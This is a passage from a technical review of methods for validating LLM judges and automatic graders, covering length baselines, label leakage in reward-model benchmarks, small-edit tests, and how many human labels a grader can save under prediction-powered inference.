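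More recent evidence from summarization suggests that smaller LLM judges still struggle to compare a text with its source. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 open models of up to 14 billion parameters rate 1,600 news summaries. They counted a case as hard if its ratings were unusually far from the predictions of a statistical model of the summary's quality and the raters' strictness. Consistency with the original article was hard for the LLMs in 75% of cases and for humans in 51%. For coherence, which a rater can judge from the summary alone, the figures were 35% and 57%. Features such as length, word choice and the number of digits partly predicted which cases would be easy for humans but hard for the LLMs, so developers could send those cases to people.

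### Answer length and hallucination detectors

Hallucination detectors try to identify false answers, often from signs that the model was uncertain. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several of them with simple measures of length. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. The detectors were:

- Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own wording was.
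- Length-normalized entropy, a similar measure of uncertainty averaged over ten sampled answers.
- Semantic entropy, which measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning.
- EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations of those answers differ.
- Effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the internal representations occupy.

The three length baselines were the length of one answer, the average length of the ten samples and the standard deviation of their lengths. The table gives the AUC of each method:

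| Method | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.637 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.732 | 0.717 | 0.829 | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.765 |
| EigenScore | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.762 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.706 |
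| Effective rank | 0.714 | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.690 | 0.703 |
| Length of one answer | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.729 |
| Average length | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.750 |
| Variation in length | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.665 |

Length measures come close to the best detector but usually score lower. A length measure has the highest AUC in only one of the six columns, Mistral on SQuAD, and only by 0.007. In the other five, the best detector leads the best length measure by 0.015 to 0.051. Semantic entropy beats average length in four columns, ties in one and loses in one.

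Choosing the best length measure for each column also overstates the baseline's performance. Variation in length was the best of the three on average for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a developer would need labels to know which one to use. Still, for Mistral, perplexity had a lower AUC on every dataset than the length of a single answer, even though perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities.

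Some detectors' scores also correlate strongly with length. For Mistral, EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89, so length accounts for about 80% of its variance. Semantic entropy's correlation was 0.63, or about 40% of its variance, so more of its variance could carry information that length does not. *The Illusion of Progress* did not compare length alone with length plus each detector, which would show how much each detector adds.

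Earlier studies had reported much better results for several detectors because the studies' correctness labels depended on answer length. They had scored each answer with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the known answer, and labelled it correct if the score was above a threshold, typically 0.3. A long answer contains many words that are not in the known answer, which lowers its score. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether they were true or not. Any detector that tracked length could therefore predict these labels well.

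When GPT-4o-mini's labels replaced those from ROUGE, perplexity's AUC for Mistral on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584. (The 0.584 differs from the figure in the table because this test gave the model no example answers.) That is a drop of 31%, and it removed about three-quarters of perplexity's margin over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the original one.

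The new labels, which come from GPT-4o-mini, could also be biased by length. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters far more often than ROUGE did, but not always. If it tends to mark long answers as wrong, length would predict its labels better than it predicts actual errors. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations. A polite refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer, so length may partly detect refusals.

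Both models are small and old by current standards, but how well length predicts seems to depend more on the task than on the date. In the two 2026 studies described earlier, length predicted errors well in chest X-ray reports and poorly in tool calls.

### Predicting the judge and predicting the truth

The baselines so far have predicted the reference labels, but some studies use surface features to predict the grader's own verdicts. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for judges that received two answers to a mathematics problem and decided whether both were correct, neither was, or only one was, and which. Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the verdict from the words in the answers or from sequences of parts of speech, such as "noun, verb, adjective". Without doing any mathematics, these classifiers predicted about 70%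 to 75% of the verdicts.

Part of this success comes from the base rate, because more than half of the verdicts were "both correct":

| Judge | Share of "both correct" verdicts | Accuracy of the best classifier | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 75.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.9% | 73.7% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.2% | 75.8% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 72.3% | 42% |

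The classifiers therefore closed about half of the gap between always predicting "both correct" and predicting every verdict correctly. Even that fraction may be too high, because each problem appeared in 36 pairings of answers, and Stephan and colleagues describe splitting the verdicts, not the problems, into training and test sets. A classifier could have done well by recognizing a problem from the training set, or by learning to tell grade-school problems, which most models solve, from competition problems, which they often get wrong.

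Stephan and colleagues' interpretation that the judges largely ignore the reasoning in the answers doesn't follow from the result, because a perfect judge's verdicts can be equally predictable. In the earlier example of 200 answers, length predicts 70% of the correct labels. A perfect judge's verdicts are identical to those labels, so length also predicts 70% of the verdicts, yet the verdicts remove all the uncertainty about the labels that length leaves. If a judge tosses a coin instead, length can't predict its verdicts, but they add no information about the labels.

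The better a baseline predicts the labels, the less any grader can add. In the example, length leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each answer's label, so no grader can add more than that. Predicting the grader's verdicts from the baseline is informative only when the prediction is nearly perfect. Verdicts that follow entirely from surface features add nothing to them. But if the best possible prediction is right 75% of the time, at least 0.5 bits per verdict remain unexplained. The useful grader in the 200-answer example added only 0.056 bits, so a grader this predictable could still add as much.

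The same study offers better evidence on whether judges add information, because it also compares the chosen answers with the correct ones. Suppose a developer has two models and uses a judge to pick the better answer to each problem. The natural baseline is to use the stronger model's answer every time, which requires reading neither answer. Stephan and colleagues found that, on average, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge improved accuracy over this baseline by 0.3 percentage points, and using Qwen 2.5 14B improved it by 0.9. Having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers generally worked at least as well.

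The gains were small partly because the judges favored stronger models even when those models were wrong. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 94.6% of the time when Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong. It judged correctly only 14.5% of the time when Gemma was right and Llama itself was wrong, although this figure comes from 62 judgments.

A judge that favors the stronger model will usually be correct. On the grade-school problems, Qwen 2.5 14B was right 93% of the time and Gemma 2 2B 38%. The published figures imply that when only one of them was right, it was Qwen in at least 97% of cases. A judge can therefore reach high accuracy on such a pair by recognizing the better model's style. Only the few cases where the weaker model alone is right can show whether the judge adds information beyond that.

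These models all date from 2024 or earlier and are much worse at mathematics than current ones. The percentages may not apply to newer judges, but the same two tests can be run on them.

### A string check that ranks models well

A very simple baseline can be enough to rank models even if it often marks individual answers wrongly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared several graders with human markers on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One grader, "contains", passes a response if any accepted answer appears in it, and never uses the question. The stricter "exact match" requires the whole response to equal an accepted answer.

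The table includes Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa. The last column shows the largest difference between the grader's score and the human score for the same model, calculated from the published scores.

| Grader | Rank correlation with humans | Scott's pi on single answers | Largest error in a model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains | 0.99 | 0.64 | 21.5 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.87 | 4.3 points |
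| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 18.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 7.5 points |
| Exact match | 0.67 | 0.47 | 56.3 points |

The differences among the highest rank correlations mean very little. Thakur and colleagues averaged these correlations over five random selections of six models. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B ranked the full set of nine models in the same order, even though their reported correlations were 0.98 and 0.93. "Contains" swapped one pair of neighboring models relative to the human ranking. GPT-4 Turbo swapped that pair and a second pair, which the human markers had separated by only two questions out of 400.

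"Contains" ranked the models well because it was too strict with all of them. It scored them 10 to 22 points lower than humans did, while the human scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. When models are only a few points apart, this variation in strictness could easily reverse their order, as it did for the one pair that "contains" swapped. Humans gave those two models 60.75% and 56.5%, and "contains" gave them 44% and 46.25%.

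Exact match failed at ranking models because it was stricter with some answer styles than others. Llama 2 13B's chat version tended to answer in full sentences, so it scored 0.25% under exact match, compared with 56.5% from human markers.

GPT-4 Turbo added essentially nothing to a string check for ranking these nine models, but it added a lot for marking single answers. The string check, "Contains", passed 55% of all answers, while the human markers passed 70%. These pass rates and the Scott's pi for "Contains" imply that it agreed with the human markers on roughly 83% of answers, and that nearly all its errors were correct answers it had failed. A developer could therefore accept the answers that pass the string check and use an LLM judge only for the rest, about a third of which were correct.

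## Can the human labels reveal whether a grader adds anything?

Agreement with human labels is good evidence for a grader only if the labels are hard to predict without doing the task. In the earlier example of 200 answers, length alone predicted 70% of the labels. If a careful person who reads the answers agrees with 95% of those labels, a grader that agrees with 90% must be using something besides length. But if the careful person agrees with only 72%, agreement of 71% could come from a grader that judges the answers as well as a person does or from one that only measures their length.

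### Validation power

Jianlin Chen and colleagues proposed a measure of this gap in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August 2026:

validation power = human ceiling − agreement of the best surface baseline

The human ceiling is how often one careful human agrees with the labels. Validation power is 25 points in the first case above and 2 points in the second. This measure describes the labels, so a developer can calculate it before testing any grader.

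Chen and colleagues fixed their surface baselines in advance. All three are logistic regressions that receive only the text of the answers, and they use:

- the number of words
- ten simple measures, such as the amount of punctuation, the number of line breaks and the frequency of hedging words like "may"
- sequences of three to five characters

The baselines involve no tuning, so the result doesn't depend on how hard someone tries to predict the labels. But a stronger predictor might recover more of the labels, in which case the true validation power is lower. The third baseline also picks up some content, because five characters can be a whole word.

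They checked the procedure by shuffling the labels and refitting the baselines. Shuffled labels contain nothing to learn, so a result clearly above chance would mean the test was leaking answers.

When validation power is zero, the agreement rate on its own is uninformative, but a nested comparison can still show that a grader adds information.

### The audit of five label sets

Chen and colleagues ran the baselines on five public sets of labels that researchers use to test graders. In MT-Bench, people voted for the better of two chatbot answers. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench test reward models, which are graders that score a language model's answers during training. Their labels mostly come from how the designers built each pair, for example by pairing a correct program with one that has a bug. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of single answers.

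| Label set | Kappa, single answers | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.068 | | |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. With shuffled labels, the kappa for pairs was at most 0.026, so all four results are above what the procedure produces by chance.

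The same baselines were right on 99.6% of pairs in a collection of scientific claims that some of the same researchers had built. The process that produced each text in that collection determined both its label and its form, so such labels can all be correct and still be useless for testing a grader.

The shortcuts seem to differ between label sets. Baselines trained on one set could be tested on another in only two of the 20 ordered pairs, because most of the sets use different kinds of labels. In those two, the character-sequence baseline's kappa was 0.157 and 0.109, well below the baselines' kappas within a single set.

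Chen and colleagues didn't measure a human ceiling for any of the five sets, so they didn't calculate validation power. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, provides enough for a rough estimate on that benchmark. It reports that two people agreed on 81% of comparisons when neither called a tie. That puts validation power at about 14 points, although the two percentages used to calculate it come from different selections of votes. Surface form closes 56% of the gap between guessing and human agreement.

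Agreement with MT-Bench's human votes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it still has some value. The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* agreed with those votes 79% to 85% of the time, 11 to 18 points above the surface baseline.

A grader can also exceed the human ceiling. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other. This can happen because individual voters sometimes depart from the majority. If two voters agree 81% of the time, a grader that always predicted the majority view could match up to about 89% of individual votes.

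### Single answers and pairs

The results depend on whether a baseline receives one answer or two. Suppose the preferred answer to an easy question has 80 words and the rejected one has 50, while the preferred answer to a hard question has 600 and the rejected one has 400. Choosing the longer answer gets both pairs right. But no single length cutoff can separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, because the rejected 400-word answer is longer than the preferred 80-word one. Scoring answers one at a time can therefore hide a preference for longer answers that is obvious when they are compared in pairs.

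Conversely, the source-only metric for machine translation partly predicted human scores across passages but couldn't rank translations of the same passage. A developer should therefore test the baseline in the same format as the grader.

Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that single-answer scoring made the public sets look sound and that pairs exposed the problem, because they compare kappa for single answers with accuracy for pairs. With equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, RewardBench's kappa of 0.303 corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, so surface form was slightly more predictive for single answers than for pairs (62.4%). The difference was larger for RM-Bench (61% against 54.7%). Only MT-Bench and RewardBench 2 were more predictable in pairs. The paper also describes MT-Bench as the cleanest set under single-answer scoring, but its kappa of 0.300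 is almost the highest in the table.

### Length in RewardBench

In RewardBench, the preferred answer is the longer one in 40.3% of pairs, so Chen and colleagues conclude that always choosing the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time. They say the designers tried to remove the length signal by making preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, but reversed it instead.

The signal is reversed overall, but this explanation is doubtful, because under such a rule none of the preferred answers would be longer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes matching lengths for only one subset, 95 chat pairs taken from two models whose answers averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters. The 59.7% is also slightly too high if any pairs have equal lengths, because ties count as successes. Equal lengths may be common in the programming pairs, where often only one or two tokens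 differ.

A breakdown in *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) shows that the direction of the signal depends on the task:

| Category | Number of pairs | Preferred answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 29.6% |
| Mathematics | 447 | 6.5% |
| Programming | 984 | 35.7% |
| Safety | 740 | 41.9% |

Much of the reversal comes from mathematics, where the designers paired reference solutions with wrong solutions from a language model. Chat Hard includes pairs whose rejected answer looks impressive but responds to a different question, to catch graders that favor appearance. This penalizes graders that favor long answers, but a grader that always chose the shorter answer would be right on about 70% of Chat Hard pairs. Only one of the 20 best open models in Lambert and colleagues' published results scored higher.

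A grader can usually tell the category from the question. If it chose the longer answer in Chat, the shorter one in Chat Hard, mathematics and safety, and picked at random in programming, it would be right on about 65% of all pairs. That is higher than the 62.4% in the audit, so the fixed baselines underestimate how predictable these labels are. Individual words can also predict the label. In the safety category, "sorry" appeared nearly 23% more often in preferred answers, because the right response there is often a refusal.

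Other datasets have the opposite bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used a test set in which the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs, so a preference for long answers raised accuracy. The study therefore reported accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Any rule based only on which answer is longer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so the average of the two is 50% regardless of the dataset's bias.

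### RM-Bench's crossed styles

RM-Bench builds a similar control into the data. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, its designers had a language model rewrite each answer so that it existed in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared each version of the preferred answer with each version of the rejected one. A grader that always chose the more elaborate style and guessed when the styles matched would have these accuracies:

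| Preferred answer's style | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Markdown | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A grader that always chose the more elaborate style would average 50%, as would one that always chose the plainer style. RM-Bench labels the three comparisons above the diagonal "hard", those on the diagonal "normal" and the three below it "easy". A large gap between the easy and hard scores shows that a grader relies on style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even leading ones struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong response.

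The audit's 54.7% for RM-Bench is the closest to chance, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the crossed design. However, *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the benchmark as having about 1,330 questions with nine comparisons each, while the audit used 3,981 pairs, or about three per question. If those were the pairs with matching styles, the baselines had no style difference to exploit, and the result is weak evidence about whether crossing helps.

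### Testing a grader with small edits

Another way to find out what a grader responds to is to change one thing in a text and check whether its verdict changes. Chen and colleagues did this with judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Take the invented claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis." Three kinds of edit are:

- **Wider scope:** "The drug may reduce pain in all adults."
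- **Greater strength:** "The drug reduces pain in adults with arthritis."
- **Harmless:** "In adults with arthritis, the drug may reduce pain."

The right verdict can change after either of the first two edits but not after the third. One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether one version claimed more than the evidence supported. The human check matters because a model that chose the right answers might miss the same errors as the automated judges. Of 478 edited pairs, 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones passed.

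Seven LLM judges gave numerical grades. None came from the model families that wrote or checked the edits. For each judge, Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff that kept its verdict the same on at least 90% of harmless edits.

| Judge | Steady after harmless edits | Changed after meaningful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
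| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 32% of meaningful edits (hits) and 5.5% of harmless ones (false alarms), so they detected some meaningful edits but missed about two-thirds of them. All seven judges noticed edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that strengthened it, at average rates of 38.3% and 26.2%. They missed the removal of a hedge like "may" 79% of the time.

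The low hit rate is partly due to the cutoff. A looser one would catch more meaningful edits but also raise more false alarms. A judge may also detect a change but rate it too small to cross the cutoff. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the figures may not apply to the best current ones.

Small edits could also show whether a judge can distinguish between criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In one test, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores contained little more information than one. The judges may have confused the criteria, or the better answers may have been better in every respect. Editing only the style and checking whether the correctness score changes would help separate these explanations.

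### A constant grader passes every stability test

A grader that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable after harmless edits and when someone repeats the test, reformats the answer or adds padding. Only meaningful edits reveal the problem, because they should change the verdict and don't. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores, 0 for stability and 1 for sensitivity.

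Real judges can also be stable for bad reasons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it strongly favored one position: the first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Its kappa was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

Averaging stability and sensitivity, a form of balanced accuracy, gives a single score that is 0.5 for both useless graders and 1 for a perfect one. The seven judges average 0.63. Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace the two scores, and reporting both is still better because the average doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes.

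They also predict that taking a majority vote of several judges would improve stability without necessarily improving sensitivity. The conclusion says they tested this, but the appendix lists the test as not yet run. The abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the scope and strength of its claims, but the relevant section says they didn't measure this, so it remains a prediction.

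### Why are MT-Bench's votes so predictable?

Chen and colleagues expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface form than labels that follow from how a pair was built, but MT-Bench's votes were the easiest to predict. The audit can't distinguish between two possible explanations. One is that the labels leak because voters reacted to length and formatting instead of judging the content. The other is that people prefer longer or better-formatted answers, in which case form is part of what the votes should measure.

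Length may also correlate with quality because stronger models tend to write more. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), rejected answers are more often short, but they also come mostly from smaller models. The paper notes that this pattern is not necessarily a bias toward length. MT-Bench compares six models, so a surface baseline could do well by learning to recognize the better models. Testing it on models absent from its training data would show how much of the 67.4% comes from recognizing models.

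Researchers could test whether form, such as length, itself affects votes by writing short and long versions of the same answer, as RM-Bench did, and having people choose between them without knowing where they came from. If people had no consistent preference, length was probably only correlated with quality in the original votes. If they favored the longer version, form itself mattered. The voters could then check the facts and vote again. If the preference disappeared, it would look more like a mistake than a considered choice.

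Even a lasting preference for form biases labels that are supposed to measure correctness, though it can help a developer predict which answers users will choose. For MT-Bench's mathematics and programming questions, researchers could compare the votes with verified solutions.

Chen and colleagues designed a related experiment for their scientific claims. Annotators would label single sentences without knowing which side of a pair each came from, and the new labels would show how much the original ones overstate a judge's accuracy. They haven't yet collected these labels.

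### Can judges ignore length when the labels don't?

*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no verbosity bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation on MT-Bench between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. Chen and colleagues reconcile this with their audit by attributing the problem to the labels instead of the judges. The two results measure different things, since a judge can ignore length even if length predicts human votes.

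However, length is unlikely to explain most of the 67.4%. If a judge agrees with 83% of the votes and its errors are unrelated to those of the surface baseline, it would agree with the baseline about 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. For the correlation to be near zero, the judges would have to disagree with people mainly on votes that the baseline predicts correctly. The baseline may instead rely on formatting or wording, but the published audit doesn't report which of the three predictors did best on MT-Bench.

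The reported correlations are also suspiciously small. With the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 from zero, yet all 21 values are within 0.011. This may be because the study presented each pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the verdicts but not the length differences, any real preference for length would cancel out. The study warns against generalizing from its single prompt and measure of length.

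Even an accurate correlation between answer length and verdicts wouldn't show that a judge is biased, because an unbiased judge will also favor longer answers if they are usually better. A direct test is to lengthen an answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues planned two edits of this kind but dropped both, because their annotators didn't agree often enough on whether the longer sentences added to the original claims. Their stability score of 0.945 therefore covers only changes in formatting, tone and word order.

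## How much human labelling can a grader replace?

A gain of 0.056 bits per answer is hard to weigh against the cost of running a grader. Developers can make the comparison easier by converting the gain into the number of human labels they no longer need.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's 10,000 answers are correct. If people label a random sample of 200 and mark 61% of them correct, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. A grader could mark all 10,000 answers, which would make random error tiny. But its pass rate may be several points too high or too low, and marking more answers doesn't fix that.

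### Correcting a grader with a small labeled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, combines the two sources:

1. The grader marks every answer. It passes 70% of the 9,800 answers that have no human label.
2. On the 200 labeled answers, the grader passes 68%, while people mark 61% correct. The grader is therefore 7 points too lenient on this sample.
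3. The developer subtracts the 7 points from the 70%, which gives an estimate of 63%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the labeled answers are a random sample. The same sum rearranges to 61% + (70% − 68%). The grader passed slightly fewer answers in the labeled sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample was a little harder than average and the human figure of 61% is a little too low.

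The developer multiplies this adjustment by a weight, because how far to trust it depends on the grader. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, a weight of 1 gives 63%, and a weight of 0.6 gives 62.2%. With many unlabeled answers, the best weight is the slope from a regression of the human labels on the grader's scores. This weight never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone, but a weight of 1 does if the grader's verdicts vary as much as the labels and their correlation with the labels is below 0.5.

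With the best weight and unlimited unlabeled answers, the labels needed for a given precision fall by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the labels.

| Correlation ρ | Factor | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 81% |

The share of labels saved is ρ², the share of variance that the grader explains. If the unlabeled answers are limited, this saving is multiplied by their share of all answers. With 200 labeled and 800 unlabeled answers, for example, the saving is four-fifths of the figure in the table.

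A grader that gives every answer the same verdict saves no human labels. Its pass rate is the same in the labeled sample as everywhere else, so the adjustment is always zero. A grader can also agree with most of the labels and still save none. If 95% of answers are correct, a grader that passes a random 95% of them will agree with the labels about 90% of the time, and its pass rate will be right on average. But the developer would still have to label enough answers to check that the pass rate is right.

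Savings also depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. The hypothetical grader with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 saves 36% of labels when half of the answers are correct, but only 17% when 90% are.

### What the grader saves beyond length

Length is free to measure, so a developer can use it for the same kind of correction without any grader. To use both, the developer fits a regression of the labels on length and the grader's score, then uses its predictions in place of the raw scores. For the two graders from the earlier example, whose correlations with the labels were 0.36 and 0.35, the results are:

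| Used for the correction | Variance explained | Factor | Labels needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Length | 16% | 1.19 | 840 |
| Length and Grader A | 16% | 1.19 | 840 |
| Length and Grader B | 28% | 1.39 | about 720 |

Grader B contributes a factor of 1.39 / 1.19 = 1.17 beyond length. This saves about 120 of the 840 labels that the developer would need with length alone, while grader A saves none. If the developer didn't use length, the factors would be 1.15 for A and 1.14 for B.

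Grader B contributes slightly more alongside length (1.17) than alone (1.14). It explains 12% of the total variance in both cases, but that 12% is a larger share of the variance left after length has explained 16%.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want to save human labels when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

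The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is right or wrong, and the judge's verdict is also one or the other.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The final estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Dorner and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is as precise as any method that meets these conditions. Its precision depends on the correlation ρ, and they prove that ρ² can't exceed one half.

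To see why, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 95 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge makes five mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. If all five mistakes are wrong answers that it passes, it passes everything and is a constant grader. In the best case for the developer, the judge fails all five wrong answers and five correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, but an answer it fails is as likely to be correct as wrong. These ten uncertain answers retain about half of the original variance (0.025 out of 0.0475), so the factor is 1.9.

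The factor can approach 2 only as the model approaches a perfect score. The proof implies a tighter limit of twice the model's score, so if a model is right 80% of the time, a judge no more accurate than the model can't achieve a factor above 1.6.

The limit is much lower when the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and Model B answers the same 80 plus 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match, so Model A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and Model B on only 85. The judge therefore ranks Model A higher, although Model B is more accurate. Human labels can correct the ranking, but adding the judge's verdicts reduces the number of labels needed by only about 1%. Dorner and colleagues prove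 that when the model is right whenever the judge is, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor for real judges, assuming unlimited unlabeled answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, each judge's own answers replaced the answer key. The factor was below 2, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

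Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helped. It raised the factor slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. The factor stayed below 2 for a model stronger than the judge.

These models are all out of date, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the judge is relative to the model. Earlier studies fit the same pattern. According to Dorner and colleagues, the gains from LLM judges rarely exceeded the equivalent of 50% more labels and never reached 100%. An equivalent method using the automatic metrics of 2018 gained only about 10%.

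### When the limit doesn't apply

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a quarter as many, to 8. Judges often have this advantage when a developer evaluates a small, cheap model for everyday use. The judge of legal answers in the first section was also more accurate than the model it judged, and its correlation of 0.76 implies a saving of a little over half of the labels.

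Marking can also be much easier than answering. A judge with the correct answer in its prompt only has to compare two texts, so it can be accurate on questions it couldn't answer itself. But someone has to produce those answers first, so the judge saves the most human labelling when a developer can reuse them to evaluate many models.

Finally, developers don't have to choose the labeled answers at random. In the example of 100 answers, every answer the judge passed was correct. If the developer somehow knew this and labeled only the answers the judge failed, each label would be as useful as 19 random ones. But if just 1% of the passed answers were wrong, the developer would have to label some of those too, and even the best division of labels between the two groups would be only about 2.9 times as efficient as random labeling. Dorner and colleagues divided the answers by exam subject instead.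 When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in all 57 subjects.

### Ranking translation metrics by the labels they save

Developers often want to know which of two systems is better rather than what each one scores. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply the method to this question in machine translation. Like Dilanni and Deutsch, they take two translations of the same passage and correlate the difference in their metric scores with the difference in their human scores, but they do so separately for each pair of systems. The squared correlation is the share of human labels that the metric saves, and they average it over all pairs.

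The table shows results for six datasets from the WMT competitions, each with 25 to 35 metrics. The last column, calculated from other figures in the study, shows how many labels people save by scoring both systems on the same passages instead of different ones.

| Dataset | Best metric | Saved by best metric | Saved by BLEU | Saved by using the same passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
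| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

Even the best metrics save less than a fifth of the labels. In five of the six datasets, using the same passages for both systems saves more labels than any metric does, and it takes no extra work. The metrics' savings are counted on top of this, and they are small partly because detecting which passages are hard doesn't count towards them.

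The usual way to rank metrics for comparing systems is to average each system's scores over all passages and correlate the metric's averages with the human ones. This gives quite a different ranking, as four of the 35 metrics for Japanese–English show:

| Metric | Correlation of average scores | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| XLsim | 0.987 (1st) | 5.6% (19th) |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.987 (2nd) | 10.1% (1st) |
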